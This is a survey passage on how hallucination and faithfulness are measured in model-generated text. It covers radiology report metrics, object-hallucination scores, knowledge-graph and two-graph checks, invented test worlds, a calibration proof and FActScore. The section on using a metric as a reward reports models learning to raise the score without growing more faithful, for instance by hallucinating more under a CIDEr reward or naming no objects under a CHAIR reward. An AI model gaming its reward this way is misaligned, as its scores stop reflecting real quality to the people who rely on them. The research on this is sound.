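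Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, found much the same using the same radiologists' error counts. For total errors, their GPT-4 judge, CheXprompt, correlated with those counts at above 0.75, while ROUGE-L, RadGraph and RadCliQ reached 0.57 at most. GPT-3.5 did much worse as the judge because it overcounted errors, so the result depends on the judge model as well as the method.

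An error count also measures report quality in absolute terms, which an F1 score doesn't. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues' own report generator, LLaVA-Rad, beat much larger models on ROUGE-L and RadGraph, but according to CheXprompt, only 6.79% of its reports on the main test set were free of clinically significant errors.

These judges also work well on only a limited range of scans. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, GREEN's error count was off by 5.3 on average. Further training on other kinds of scan reduced this difference to 3.1.

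### The case for the short list

Word matching on a fixed list takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time. GREEN takes one to four seconds per report on an expensive graphics card, and GPT-4 takes up to 22 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds for ROUGE. A developer who wants to score every saved version of a model on thousands of texts may only be able to use the faster metric. Hospitals often can't send patients' reports to a commercial model.

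A short list can also focus on important findings. The 14 chest X-ray labels include findings that doctors act on, such as fluid in or around the lungs. A plain F1 score over a graph gives every entity the same weight, so missing a remark about healthy bones can lower the score as much as missing a disease. GREEN addresses this by using the model to identify significant errors, but that reintroduces a judgment on which radiologists disagree.

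CHAIR scores are only partly comparable over the years, which weakens the usual argument for keeping an old metric. In 2018, CHAIR-s, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, was between 7.4% and 17.7%. Zhong and colleagues report 49% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a far more capable model, but they asked it to describe each image in detail, and CHAIR-s rises with the number of objects mentioned. If each object has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a caption with two objects has about a 10% chance of an error and a caption with ten has about a 40% chance. Chen and colleagues report results at two output lengths, which helps with comparison. Comparisons between papers are safe only if the prompt, the length and the images are the same.

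### When the metric is also the reward

Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning, using a score as the reward. Any gap between the score and faithfulness then matters more, because the model can learn to raise the score without making its text more faithful.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a captioning model called TopDown to maximize CIDEr raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Of the five models they trained both with and without the CIDEr reward, three hallucinated more with it, one hallucinated less, and one hallucinated about the same amount.

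Using CHAIR as the reward would create a different problem because, as Wysoczańska and colleagues point out, a model can lower its CHAIR score by naming no listed objects at all. Even with an open vocabulary, a reward for precision needs a second term to balance it. MOCHa's reward penalizes a caption if an entailment model finds that it contradicts a human one, and adds a bonus for similarity in meaning to the human caption. Captions lost detail when the reward included only the penalty, and the bonus alone did not reduce hallucinations.

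Wysoczańska and colleagues saw the same effect when they used OVFact to select training captions. Training on the captions with the highest precision produced a model that described less. Training on those with the highest F1, using 40% of the data, raised precision by three points and hardly changed recall.

The reward used to train a model to write chest X-ray reports can itself use a fixed label list. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARIVE with rewards based on CheXbert and RadGraph, plus one for looking at the right part of the image. They scored its reports with 5, 14 and 55 labels, which shows how the choice of list affects the scores for the same texts. A radiologist also graded 100 reports per system from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable as written), without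 knowing which system had produced them. The table compares ARIVE with PriorRG, another specialist system, and Qwen3.5, a general model not specially trained for the task.

| | 5 labels | 14 labels | 55 labels | RadGraph | Radiologist's mean grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIVE | 0.652 | 0.603 | 0.515 | 0.271 | 3.47 |
| PriorRG | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.511 | 0.270 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.200 | 3.51 |

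ARIVE leads PriorRG by 0.066 on the 14 labels it trained on, but by only 0.004 on the 55 labels, which is not statistically significant. Qwen3.5 scores lowest on every automatic metric but received the highest grade from the radiologist, who preferred ARIVE's report to Qwen3.5's in 31 cases, preferred Qwen3.5's in 34 and graded them equal in 35.

The missing-record problem may partly explain this. Qwen3.5's 100 reports had 216 observations that were not in the real reports, compared with 66 for ARIVE. An automatic metric counts an extra positive finding as an error. Some of the extra observations were plainly wrong, such as a breathing tube in a patient whose real report has none. But the radiologist could see the X-ray and may have accepted others as correct or harmless. The real reports were also an imperfect reference, since the radiologist thought 19% of them needed more than minor edits.

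Adding the rewards improved ARIVE's scores even on metrics that were not part of the reward. The 14-label score, which was part of it, rose from 0.550 to 0.603. Of the two that were not, the 55-label score rose from 0.501 to 0.515 and GREEN rose from 0.320 to 0.360. However, all of these metrics use the same reference reports, and the radiologist graded only the final version of ARIVE, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the improvement.

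## Checking text against a knowledge graph

A list of 14 findings or 80 objects covers one narrow subject. A knowledge graph such as Wikidata records facts about millions of people, places and works, so an evaluator could in principle use it to check text on almost any subject. But the evaluator still has to turn sentences into graph entries. This is much harder than matching "by the river" to "riverside", because there are thousands of relations and many things share a name.

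### Two designs

One method is to check the text against an existing knowledge graph. *KEA Explain* describes one such system, KGR, which extracts claims from a language model's reasoning, looks them up in a graph and corrects those that conflict with it. If the writer did not also work from that graph, the check measures factuality rather than faithfulness, and its accuracy depends on how correct and complete the graph is.

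The other way measures faithfulness by comparing a graph built from the source with one built from the output. FactAlign, which *KEA Explain* (2025) also describes, matches each output triple to the source triple closest in meaning and treats a poor match as a hallucination. It ignores anything without a proper name, so many claims go unchecked. Building both graphs from the texts removes the need for a ready-made graph, but the program can make errors when extracting triples from the source as well as from the output.

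Both designs involve roughly the same steps. Take the sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw."

1. **Extract** a triple: (Curie, was born in, Warsaw).
2. **Link** each name to an entity. "Curie" should be Marie Curie, not her husband Pierre, and "Warsaw" should be the Polish capital, not the town in Indiana.
3. **Map** the phrase "was born in" to a relation in the graph, such as "place of birth".
4. **Look up** the finished triple, or compare it with the triples from the source.

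Some systems use the graph's rules to prevent mistakes. In *Wikontic* (2025), a language model first assigns a type to each entity, such as "person" or "film". Wikidata's rules then determine which relations can connect those types, and the model chooses among them. This prevents the model from recording that a film directed a person, but not from confusing the two Curies, because both are people with a birthplace.

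Linking names to entities in the graph is often the hardest step. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes an automatic check of facts that language models had written for expert systems, programs that reason from stored facts and rules. When the checking program found the right Wikidata entity, over 95% of the facts matched Wikidata. Most failures came from picking the wrong entity among what could be hundreds with similar names. The 95% figure excludes facts the program couldn't link, which may concern more obscure things, on which language models are probably less accurate.

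An evaluator can ask a language model whether a triple is true instead of looking it up, but obscure names can also cause errors with this method. In *CREATE* (2026), a test of creative association, the open model gpt-oss-120b judged triples with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 against 346 human labels. It wrongly rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann, citing "no verifiable record" of McPhail.

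### How mapping errors add up

Suppose each of the four steps is right 90% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The share of triples that survive all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

Most triples have two names to link, so it may be more accurate to count five steps, in which case only 59% of triples would be right. For 95% of triples to be right after four steps, each step would have to be right almost 99% of the time.

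Suppose a text makes 100 claims, of which 90 are true and in the graph. If a damaged triple never matches the graph, about 59 of the true claims match. The program flags the other 31 along with the 10 false claims, so only about a quarter of the 41 flagged claims are real errors.

The independence assumption matters because one convoluted sentence can cause mistakes at several steps, which concentrates them in fewer triples. The share of triples free of mistakes would be 90% if the mistakes always coincided and 60% if they never did.

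An accuracy of 90% is realistic for a single step. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) present TRACE-KG, a system that turns technical documents into graphs. They checked 249 of its decisions about which names in three industrial standards refer to the same thing, and 222 (89%) were right.

Some mistakes cause false alarms and others hide real errors:

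| Mistake | Existing graph | Two graphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extractor skips a claim in the text | Hides any error in the claim | Hides any error in the claim |
| Extractor skips a fact in the source | Does not arise | False alarm |
| Wrong entity for a name | Usually a false alarm | Usually a false alarm |
| Relation too broad | Can hide an error | Can hide an error |
| Same misreading of source and text | Does not arise | Can hide an error |
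| True fact missing from the graph | False alarm | Does not arise if the source lacks it too |

Linking a name to the wrong entity can cause false alarms and hide real errors. If a text about Marie Curie correctly says that "Curie" was born in Warsaw, a program that links the name to Pierre Curie, who was born in Paris, will flag the sentence. The program would also accept a false sentence saying that Marie was born in Paris if it made the same linking mistake.

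In the last row, a true claim that the source lacks is unsupported, so the two-graph design is right to flag it.

### Comparing graphs of legal documents

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, applied the two-graph design to answers about contracts and court opinions. Their program extracts graphs from the document, the question and the answer, then calculates two shares:

entity grounding = answer entities found in the document or question / all answer entities

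relation preservation = answer relations found in the document or question / all answer relations

The final score is a weighted average, with about 70% of the weight on entities.

The researchers generated 1,100 question-answer pairs from 25 leases and 25 court opinions. They made false versions by swapping names, such as one property company for another, or by introducing contradictions. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

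| | Contracts | Court opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalluGraph | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Entailment model | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The entailment model, which needs no graph, was nearly as good on contracts. Across the legal tests, entity grounding alone had an AUC of 0.87, relation preservation alone had 0.65, and the two together had 0.89. Most of the performance comes from checking names, which works well on a test whose errors include many swapped names. An answer that says the landlord pays rent to the tenant contains all the right names, so only the weaker relation check could catch it.

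The method also needs long texts full of names. On TruthfulQA, a set of short general questions, more than 70% of the graphs were empty or nearly empty, and the AUC fell to 0.42. In legal documents, complicated clauses sometimes caused the extractor to miss entities, which lowered the scores of correct answers.

### Detectors for answers drawn from a graph

Linking is unnecessary if the answer is already an entity in the graph. In *question answering over a knowledge graph*, a program retrieves a small part of the graph, called a subgraph, and a language model picks the answer from it. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains a small neural network to detect wrong answers, using the question, the subgraph and the chosen entity's position in it.

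The table gives F1 scores for detecting wrong answers on three sets of questions. WebQSP consists of real search queries, CWQ has more complex questions, and PUGG is in Polish.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Ten repeated answers, checked for consistency | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

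Over 71% of the answers in CWQ and PUGG are wrong, so flagging every answer gets a high F1 score, and KG-Guard looks barely useful by that measure. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, shows a clearer advantage, with 94.2 against 71.7 on CWQ and 90.0 against 71.6 on PUGG. On WebQSP, GPT-5-mini was usually right when it flagged an answer (85.3% precision) but found only 45.3% of the wrong ones.

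The flags also help correct answers. When Sawczyn and colleagues told the answering model which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, the share of WebQSP questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4%.

These labels measure correctness, not faithfulness to the graph. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is missing from the benchmark's answer list, so lucky guesses pass and any correct answer that the list omits is labelled a hallucination. KG-Guard also needs labelled answers for training, and the researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of answering model and retrieval method.

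A related detector examines the answering model's internal activity. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, gave two small open models questions about films, each with up to about 20 triples. They measured how much of each model's attention went to the triples that connect the question to the answer, and how closely its internal representation of the answer resembled the relevant triples. They then added six surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas.

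The full detector had an AUC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. Without the surface features, these fell to 0.66 and 0.67, so much of the detector's performance depended on how the answer looked. The F1 scores for hallucinated answers were only 0.54 and 0.46. The detector would also be hard to use in practice, because the researchers found the connecting triples using the correct answers, which wouldn't ordinarily be available.

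### Open-ended answers and damaged graphs

Most tests of this kind have short answers, such as the name of a company's founder. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) introduced OKGQA, a set of questions to be answered in a paragraph. They include why Nixon resigned and how the leadership styles of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates differ. For each question, the researchers collected the facts within two steps of the named entities in DBpedia and cut them to an average of about 150.

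They scored the paragraphs with FActScore and SAFE, which split a text into short statements and check each one (see "Splitting free text into claims"). FActScore uses Wikipedia as evidence and SAFE uses Google searches. The table shows the share of supported statements for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Material given to the model | FActScore | SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 87.4% |
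| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Chains of linked triples | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| A connected subgraph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

Graph facts improved both scores, and improved them more when the model was also given the connections between the facts. The two scores in the first row differ by 27 points, which is more than any of these gains. Some of that gap may come from true statements that a web search can confirm but the Wikipedia evidence can't, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

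A second version, OKGQA-P, tests models with damaged graphs. The researchers swapped relations between triples, replaced relations with similar but incorrect ones, reconnected triples to the wrong entities, or deleted triples. With half the graph damaged, models given separate triples or chains had lower FActScores than models that reasoned step by step without a graph. When relations were replaced, the graph helped only until about 40% of it was damaged, though models given connected subgraphs were less affected by damage.

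OKGQA uses a graph as the source but doesn't check the answers against it. A model can lose points for faithfully repeating a fact from a damaged graph, or gain them by ignoring the graph and answering correctly from memory. The benchmark therefore measures whether a graph makes answers more *factual*, not whether the answers are faithful to the graph. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reports the second case in a small trial, where a capable model could still answer correctly when the program had failed to retrieve the facts it needed. A check of the final answer would have missed that failure.

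### Well-formed graphs can still be wrong

A program can easily check that a graph follows its own rules, for example that every birthplace is a place, but a graph that passes can still misrepresent its source.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in a related task. They asked five language models to turn written descriptions into *world models*, which are formal lists of the players, possible states, actions and probable outcomes in a situation. Planning software can use these lists to choose actions. Each language model formalized nine simple games three times, for 135 attempts in total.

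A mechanical check tested whether each of the 135 world models ran and was internally consistent (for example, whether its probabilities added up to 1), and 134 passed. The researchers then compared these with their own reference versions, ignoring differences in names and order. Only 28 matched exactly, and the average F1 score was 0.37. All 135 also passed an automatic checklist of required content, so neither check revealed the mismatches.

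For the games, the models mostly added structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 included bid levels that the description had explicitly ruled out, and its world model grew to 101 states. For a separate set of open-ended situations, four of the five models mostly left things out.

The 28 matches understate how many of the world models were faithful. The same game can have several reasonable formalizations, and the comparison penalizes a model for splitting one state into two. All five models did poorly on some of the same games, which the researchers take as evidence that the descriptions of those games allow more than one reading. A model that allows a bid the description forbids is still wrong under any reading. The comparison stops after three moves, however, so it could have missed later differences.

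Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *OntoKG-EQ*, found a milder case in graphs of stock market data. The graphs passed their structural checks, but only 19 of 21 findings came with enough evidence. The other two lacked the trading volumes that their conclusions depended on.

The same limit applies to a proof in the HalluGraph paper. Noël and colleagues show that an answer gets the maximum score if its graph fits entirely inside the source graph, and they call such an answer "provably grounded". But the proof covers only the two graphs, so the answer may still be unfaithful if the extractor misread either text.

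To see what extractors get wrong, Abolhasani and colleagues compared 64 of TRACE-KG's triples with the passages they came from. Half came from cases where the graph had supported a fact from the original article, and half from cases where it had not. They judged each triple's three parts by hand, making 192 judgments in total.

| Judgment | Successful cases | Failed cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully supported | 88 | 77 |
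| Correct but too general | 6 | 9 |
| Distorted | 2 | 6 |
| Invented | 0 | 4 |

Distortion was twice as common as invention, and over-general wording was more common than both combined. The counts are small, and the sample contains far more failed cases than the system normally produces, so the error rate would be lower in practice. Still, a search for invented names would have missed most of these errors. Six of the eight distortions were in the relation, the part that HalluGraph checks least well.

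### Dates, hedges and negation

The researchers' definition of distortion includes dropping a condition. A plain triple has no place for a condition, a date, a degree of certainty or the word "not". These details are called *qualifiers*.

| Invented sentence | Likely triple | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berg ran the bank until 2014. | (Berg, ran, bank) | She no longer runs it |
| Berg allegedly took a bribe. | (Berg, took, bribe) | Nobody has proved it |
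| The drug slightly lowers blood pressure. | (drug, lowers, blood pressure) | The effect is small |
| The drug does not cause fever. | (drug, causes, fever) | The meaning is reversed |

A careful extractor would skip the last sentence or use a relation such as "does not cause", but many graphs have no such relation.

The loss affects the two designs differently. Suppose the source contains the sentence about the alleged bribe and a summary drops "allegedly". If the extractor also drops the word from the source, both graphs contain the same triple, and the score doesn't penalize a serious error. If an evaluator instead checks a correctly hedged sentence against an existing graph, the extractor turns the allegation into a plain accusation. The graph contains no matching triple, so the evaluator flags the accurate sentence as an error.

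Extraction instructions can encourage a model to drop qualifiers. The prompt in *SocraticKG* (2026) requires short noun phrases for entities and short standard verbs for relations, and it forbids clauses inside an entity. These rules produce a tidy graph, but they leave no obvious place for "allegedly" or "only if the patient is over 65".

Some builders prefer to drop a statement entirely rather than store it without its conditions. The climate science graph in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) represents experiments, metrics and results as separate entities, so a chain of links can record the conditions under which a finding holds. If the schema can't express a condition, the program removes the statement, even when the triple is correct but incomplete. This leaves more gaps in the graph, which cause false alarms,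 but fewer overstatements that could hide errors.

Richer formats, such as those of Wikidata and TRACE-KG, attach qualifiers to the triple. TRACE-KG has eight fields for details such as time, place, conditions and uncertainty. Turning off qualifier extraction reduced the share of test facts that its graph could support from 91.4% to 82.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component. *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026) proposes extending the triple itself to handle negation.

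*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses qualifiers to score generated text. One of its examples is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." TriQua turns this into a base triple for the population and qualifiers for the date and the exclusion. A language model checks them together against retrieved evidence and marks the parts that are wrong. The base triple and the two qualifiers each count as one unit, so a wrong year would reduce the score to 2/3. A method that treats the sentence as a single claim would give it 0.

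Splitting the sentence into separate plain triples would also allow partial credit, but one of those triples would be (France, has population of, 64.5 million). A checker would reject that triple if it found the total that includes overseas departments.

TriQua's scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with human fact-checks, across five checking models. RefChecker, which uses plain triples, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90, so the advantage is small. TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models, at about 8 percentage points compared with 8 to 10 for RefChecker. Biographies contain many dates and places but probably few hedges, so these results provide little evidence of how well TriQua handles words like "allegedly".

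Partial credit also suits some qualifiers better than others. If only the year is wrong, most of the France sentence is still correct. But a text might report that a court convicted Berg when it acquitted her. If the format stores the verdict as a qualifier of (Berg, stood trial for, bribery), the sentence still gets half the credit, even though it is wrong about the fact most readers want to know.

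TriQua gains this flexibility by giving up the fixed schema. Its relations and qualifier labels can be any words that fit the sentence, so a program can't simply look them up, and a language model has to decide whether the evidence supports them.

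## Test worlds whose facts are all known

An evaluator who checks text against an existing knowledge graph can rarely be sure that a claim missing from the graph is false. Evaluators can avoid this problem by deciding all the facts first, then producing the training data or documents from them. The record is then complete, and the evaluator knows exactly which facts a model could have learned.

### A model trained only on triples

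In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained language models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, using only triples from Google's knowledge graph. They tested each model by giving it a subject and a relation and letting it complete the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the training data gave for that subject and relation. If the model had to name a track on an album, for example, any track listed for that album would be correct.

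The models can only answer with an object, so they cannot make claims outside the schema, and a program can look up each answer. The models had no source other than their training data, so the test measures faithfulness to that data.

The smallest training set was 1% of the graph, or about 6.5 million triples, and the largest model had roughly 250 parameters for each triple. Even after the longest training, this model hallucinated in about 5% of its answers about facts it had seen. The rate fell to about 1.5% at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next word, but the model also gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several.

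Models took at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest error rate for their size, while developers usually train language models on their text only once or a few times. Models of the same size made more errors when they had more triples to learn.

The researchers also tested the models on triples they had kept out of training. Every model hallucinated on at least 50% of these, and training for many passes eventually raised the rate.

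### Three causes of error

Suppose a language model says that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. There are three possible causes:

- The training data never gave her birthplace.
- The training data gave it, but the model didn't retain it.
- The training data contained the false claim, and the model learned it.

With ordinary web text, researchers usually can't tell which cause is responsible for an error, because they don't know everything the text contains. Hron and colleagues could check whether the triple was in the training set. The first cause applies if it was missing, and the second if it was there. The third can't produce an error in this test, because an answer that repeats a mistake in the graph counts as correct.

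They also put all the facts about a subject into the same set. Otherwise a model might have deduced a person's age from a date of birth in the training data, and the evaluation could have counted the correct answer as a hallucination.

### Which results depend on the triples

This control makes the data very unlike ordinary text. Each fact appears once, in one form, and few facts follow from others.

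The 5% error rate and the need for 20 passes probably depend on the lack of repetition. Web text repeats well-known facts many times in different words, which gives a model some of the benefit of extra passes. The results may be a better guide to obscure facts that appear only once.

The finding that more data leads to more errors depends on the same feature, because every additional triple is a new fact to memorize, while additional web text partly repeats what a model has already seen.

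The 50% rate on unseen facts depends on how much a model can infer. Nobody can work out the names of an album's tracks from facts about other albums. A collection with more predictable facts would give a lower rate, and one with only birth dates would give a rate close to 100%.

The advantage of larger models on a fixed set of facts seems to depend less on the format, and Hron and colleagues expect it to generalize. But all the errors in their study are failures of memory, so the 5% figure doesn't estimate how often a model misreads a document in its prompt.

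They also trained detectors to recognize each model's hallucinations, and found that the errors of larger models were harder to detect. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area depends on how common errors are, although they describe it as independent of that, because flagging answers at random gives an area equal to the share of errors.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half the answers are wrong, 94% of its flags are right, but if only 5% are wrong, 46% of its flags are right, even though the detector is no worse at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The result still matters in practice, because flags on a better model's answers are less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that a larger model's errors look more like correct answers.

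### Biographies of invented people

Researchers can restore some of the missing features by generating biographies of people who don't exist. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a typical method. A program draws names from 160 million combinations, then gives each person a random birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 fields of study and one of 263 employers. It has five sentence patterns for each attribute. Those for birth dates include "was born on" and "came into this world on". Because the values are random, a model has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing an unknown person's birth city.

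In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 44 million parameters on similar biographies. For each person, they kept some sentence patterns for testing, so the model couldn't succeed just by repeating a memorized sentence. A model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability over all the cities in proportion to how common they are. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began making overconfident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about people it knew.

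A lack of paraphrase in the training data is therefore not the only cause of errors on unseen facts. These biographies still leave out inference, because no fact in them follows from another.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) adds facts that have to be inferred. It describes invented people using 39 relations, including eight symmetric ones, such as spouse, and eight inverse pairs, such as child and parent. If Ana is recorded as Ben's parent, then Ben is Ana's child, even if no sentence says so. A checker for such a world has to include the implied facts as well as the recorded ones.

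*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) adds the third cause of error, conflicting training data. It gives 1,000 invented people conflicting biographies and another 1,000 consistent ones. The researchers also use DynamicQA, a collection of real facts that change over time or are disputed, to check whether their findings extend to natural conflicts. The check is valuable because random attributes and sentence patterns poorly imitate how real sources disagree.

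### Invented documents for testing retrieval

Invented facts are also useful for testing existing models, whose training data is unknown. A model that answers a question correctly after reading a document may have used the document or its memory. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable by models without the accompanying text. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% on it with no text. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) describes cases where supplying the right paragraphs even lowered performance.

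Gu and colleagues built two versions of the same world to measure how much memory contributes to a model's answers. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata and had a language model write several thousand linked documents from them. One version has the real names and the other has invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences are otherwise the same. The researchers then asked six models 1,200 questions that each required two to four facts, and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones (F1).

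Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. One round of document retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Alternating between retrieval and reasoning made the gap 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than it had been without documents. When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from failing to find the right documents rather than from misreading them.

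In a second task, the models had to reach a target page by following links. In the real-name version, when GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its reasoning in 48% of steps mentioned something it hadn't yet come across. This fell to 35% when it could also read the pages. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the figures were 60% and 15%. One model reasoned about Belgium before Belgium had appeared on any page.

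The comparison isolates the effect of familiar names, but it doesn't test natural writing, because a language model wrote both versions.

Other invented worlds are easier to regenerate. *PhantomWiki* (2025) creates a new universe of characters on demand, and models' F1 scores fell sharply as its questions required more reasoning and more documents. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains models on questions about 1,000 people in 100 family trees, then tests them on new universes of 1,000 and 10,000 people. Success on these tests would show that a model can handle new people, but not that it can handle new kinds of fact, because the training questions cover only friends and immediate family.

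*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* generates a simulated set of company files. A program fills a database, then uses templates to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations that refer to the same people. Some questions ask about plausible names that appear nowhere in the files, or about details that a document doesn't contain. Any specific answer to these questions must be invented, which would be hard to guarantee with real documents.

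In the most detailed test of made-up answers, GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of questions about recorded facts and made up answers to 2.1% of questions with no recorded answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 95.1% of the first group right but made up answers to 17.3% of the second. The paper concludes that finding recorded facts and not inventing missing ones are distinct abilities. They are still closely related, since the three of the ten models that were worst at finding facts also invented the most.

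The scores changed little when the program generated new files. Across four sets, the overall accuracy of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 varied by only 1.5 points, although a weaker model's varied by 6.1. This is good evidence that the scores are reliable, but the study didn't compare them with performance on real documents, which can contain contradictions, scanning errors and inconsistent formatting.

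The paper argues that a system that fails on invented documents will also fail on real ones, though success on invented documents does not guarantee success on real ones. The claim about failure is plausible for a company's private files, which are equally unfamiliar to the model. It is doubtful for documents about well-known people and places, because Gu and colleagues found that familiar names make the task easier.

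### A proof about a world of separate facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses an imaginary world to prove a lower limit on how often certain models generate falsehoods. Each training document contains at most one fact, and all of these facts are true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones. After training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true.

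The model must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in the kind of text it learned from.

Suppose a model is trained on a million posts that each describe what someone had for lunch, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, implies that about half of future posts will describe lunches that aren't in the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to unseen lunches. The model can't tell which of these are true, and almost all are false, so about half its output will be false.

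More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − c − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where

- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n
- c is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1
- s describes how rare truths are, with at least e^s false statements for each true one
- n is the number of training documents.

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and truths are rare, so the limit is roughly the share of facts seen once minus the miscalibration.

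The result is narrower than the title suggests. Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable, since further training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated. They also see no similar statistical reason for errors in text written from a given document, because a program could check the text against the document and reject unsupported claims. The proof is about what a model remembers, so it does not apply to the faithfulness of summaries.

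The assumptions also leave out connections between facts. If someone ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, then that person has eaten there before. People who have the same lunch every day are also predictable. Real documents usually contain several facts, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this might lower the minimum rate.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the hallucination rate changes with the share of facts seen only once in training. They used lists of film facts, each giving two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and very simple models that predict each entry from only the previous one. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This increase fits the theory, but the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model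 and data. In further experiments, which included larger language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

The hardest assumption to accept is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this holds and true statements are rare, a model has almost no chance of generating a true statement it hasn't seen. But the best of Hron and colleagues' models got about half of the unseen facts right. The test made this easier by supplying the subject and relation.

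Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a group of plausible unseen statements, each of which is true with a probability between α and β. Among the statements a model generates from this group, the expected ratio of true to false lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α and β are both one half, the model produces on average one new true statement for every false one, and an evaluator that had only the training facts to check against would count both as hallucinations.

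## Splitting free text into claims

The facts of an invented world are all known, but most texts that people want to check are about the real world and can contain claims of any kind. *Decompose-then-verify* counts errors in such texts without a schema. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, short statements each meant to contain one piece of information. A program then checks each claim against evidence and reports the share that is supported. Because the claims come from the text itself, the check can include phrases that wouldn't match any field in a schema.

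### FActScore

The best-known version is FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. They asked language models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, because biographies consist mostly of specific facts. The automatic version then has four steps:

1. **Split.** OpenAI's InstructGPT breaks each sentence into atomic claims.
2. **Retrieve.** A search program finds the Wikipedia passages most relevant to each claim.
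3. **Judge.** A language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. **Average.** The program calculates the share of supported claims in each biography, then averages over all the biographies.

For a text y with a list of claims A and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|.

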